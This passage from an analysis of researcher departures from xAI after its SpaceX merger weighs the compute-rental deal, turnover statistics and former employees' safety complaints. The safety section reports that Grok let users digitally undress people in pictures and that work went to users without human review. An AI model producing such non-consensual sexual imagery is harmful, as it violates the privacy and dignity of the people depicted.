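xAI also kept Colossus 2, which is much larger. Krietzberg puts the two data centres together at well over a million chips. If he and Axios counted chips in the same way, SpaceX rented out about a fifth of them at most. He concluded that the deal was more of a pivot than a surrender, and Tejas Dessai, an analyst at the investment firm Global X, told him that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working for them". This might reassure an investor, but a researcher who wants to build the best model could find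 a pivot to renting out data centres just as discouraging as a surrender.

The deal came too late to explain most of the 50 exits, because SpaceX announced it only eight days before The Information published its count. The team leaders who left in early May may have known about it in advance, but anyone who left in February or March almost certainly didn't.

Later events suggest that Musk hadn't given up. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, and Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) attributes this account to The Information, which heard it from five insiders. By late November SpaceX was also renting computing power to Google, and Musk had reportedly renamed the AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to International Business Times UK's *Elon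 Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The name sounds more like an angry boss's taunt than a plan he was happy with.

The people who doubted in the spring that Grok would catch up by mid-year seem to have been right. Musk probably still wanted it to catch up, at least in coding, although some people thought he no longer did.

### Sexual content and safety

A researcher might also leave because of what Grok was used for, however well it worked. One of The Verge's sources described colleagues as disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and weak safety standards. They had a recent reason to be upset, because in January Grok had let users digitally undress people in pictures.

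The first source told Field that xAI had let its safety team go and that little remained beyond basic filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material. The second said engineers released their work straight to users, and that for a long time no human reviewed it. He thought Musk was deliberately making Grok "more unhinged" because Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

The two former employees made specific claims that agree with each other, but these are better evidence about xAI's safety practices than about why other people left. Both had left by mid-February, so they could only describe the mood among colleagues at that point, and neither gave a number. If safety had driven many of the later exits, more of those people might have gone to Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, but only two are known to have done so.

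Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon became one of its leaders, makes a related allegation in a lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX for retaliation and wrongful discharge. He alleges that he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety made it almost certain that xAI would break the law, and that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, refused to put safety measures in place. According to Claims Journal, he says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

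Kim left about five months before the merger and says he didn't choose to leave. If a court accepted all his allegations, it would be more believable that people had clashed over safety inside the company and that those who stayed had learned to keep quiet about it. That still wouldn't show that anyone resigned over safety in 2026.

Kim and The Verge's second source also blame different people. Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored him, while the source says Musk himself wanted fewer restrictions. Musk may have asked for testing and then objected to the restrictions it led to. But if Ba was the main obstacle, safety should have become a weaker reason to leave after he resigned in February.

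### Compared with normal turnover

If all 50 came from the roughly 200 researchers xAI had in late 2025, it lost 25% of them in the 101 days from 2 February to 14 May.

If only half of those who left were researchers, the rate falls to 12.5%. Both figures are rough, because the count of 200 is a few months old and leaves out new hires.

The best comparison is with other startups bought by larger companies. In *Organizational Mismatch*, J. Daniel Kim (2020) used US Census records to follow 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared them with people of similar age, earnings and gender who applied for jobs with the same buyers and joined in the same year. In the first year, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires.

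The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to compare retention at AI labs. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole. It left out xAI because the company was too new. SignalFire (2026) reported attrition of about 9%, presumably per year, among engineers at 12 large technology companies.

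The table converts these figures to a period of 101 days, on the assumption that people leave at a steady rate.

| Group | Share who left | Equivalent over 101 days |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's researchers, if all 50 were researchers | 25% in 101 days | 25% |
| xAI's researchers, if only 25 were | 12.5% in 101 days | 12.5% |
| Employees of acquired startups | 34% in the first year | 11% |
| Ordinary hires at the same buyers | 12% in the first year | 3% |
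| Meta | 36% within two years | 6% |
| OpenAI | 33% within two years | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% within two years | 3% |
| Anthropic | 20% within two years | 3% |
| Engineers at large technology companies | About 9% a year | 3% |

On either assumption, xAI was losing researchers at least twice as fast as Meta or OpenAI normally lose staff. But its rate clearly exceeded that of other acquired startups only if most of the 50 people who left were researchers. The number of engineers who worked on Grok isn't public. If researchers and engineers together numbered about 460, 50 exits in 101 days would be typical for a newly acquired startup.

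The 11% isn't exact either. The Census study counted people as gone in the first year if they did no work for the buyer in the following calendar year. That period was often shorter than 12 months, so the true 12-month rate may have been higher. The study also excluded founders, people who joined a startup in its first quarter and people who worked for the buyer for less than two quarters. The last group would include many who left xAI soon after the merger. Like The Information's count, the study couldn't separate resignations from firings.

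J. Daniel Kim argues that the difference arises because acquired employees chose to work for a startup but didn't choose the company that bought it. The difference was larger when the startup was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, and among high earners, who tend to have better options elsewhere. AI researchers certainly have such options, but the explanation only partly fits xAI, because its staff had chosen to work for Musk and still worked for him after the merger.

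*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the 2024 version of the study, finds that acquired employees are less likely to leave if they had worked at the startup for a long time, its founders stayed together, and the buyer kept it as a separate organisation. xAI was less than three years old at the merger. All its co-founders except Musk had gone by the end of March, and in May he announced that it would stop being a separate company. High turnover was therefore predictable, even without unusually long hours or unusually good offers.

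In the third quarter of 2026, DeepMind hired about two researchers and engineers for each one who left, according to Zeki's data. In 2025 the ratio was three to one at Meta, 5.7 to one at OpenAI and 22 to one at Anthropic. To match even DeepMind's ratio, xAI would have had to hire about 100 people to work on Grok in those 101 days. It was recruiting hard, but SpaceX hasn't said how many people it hired.
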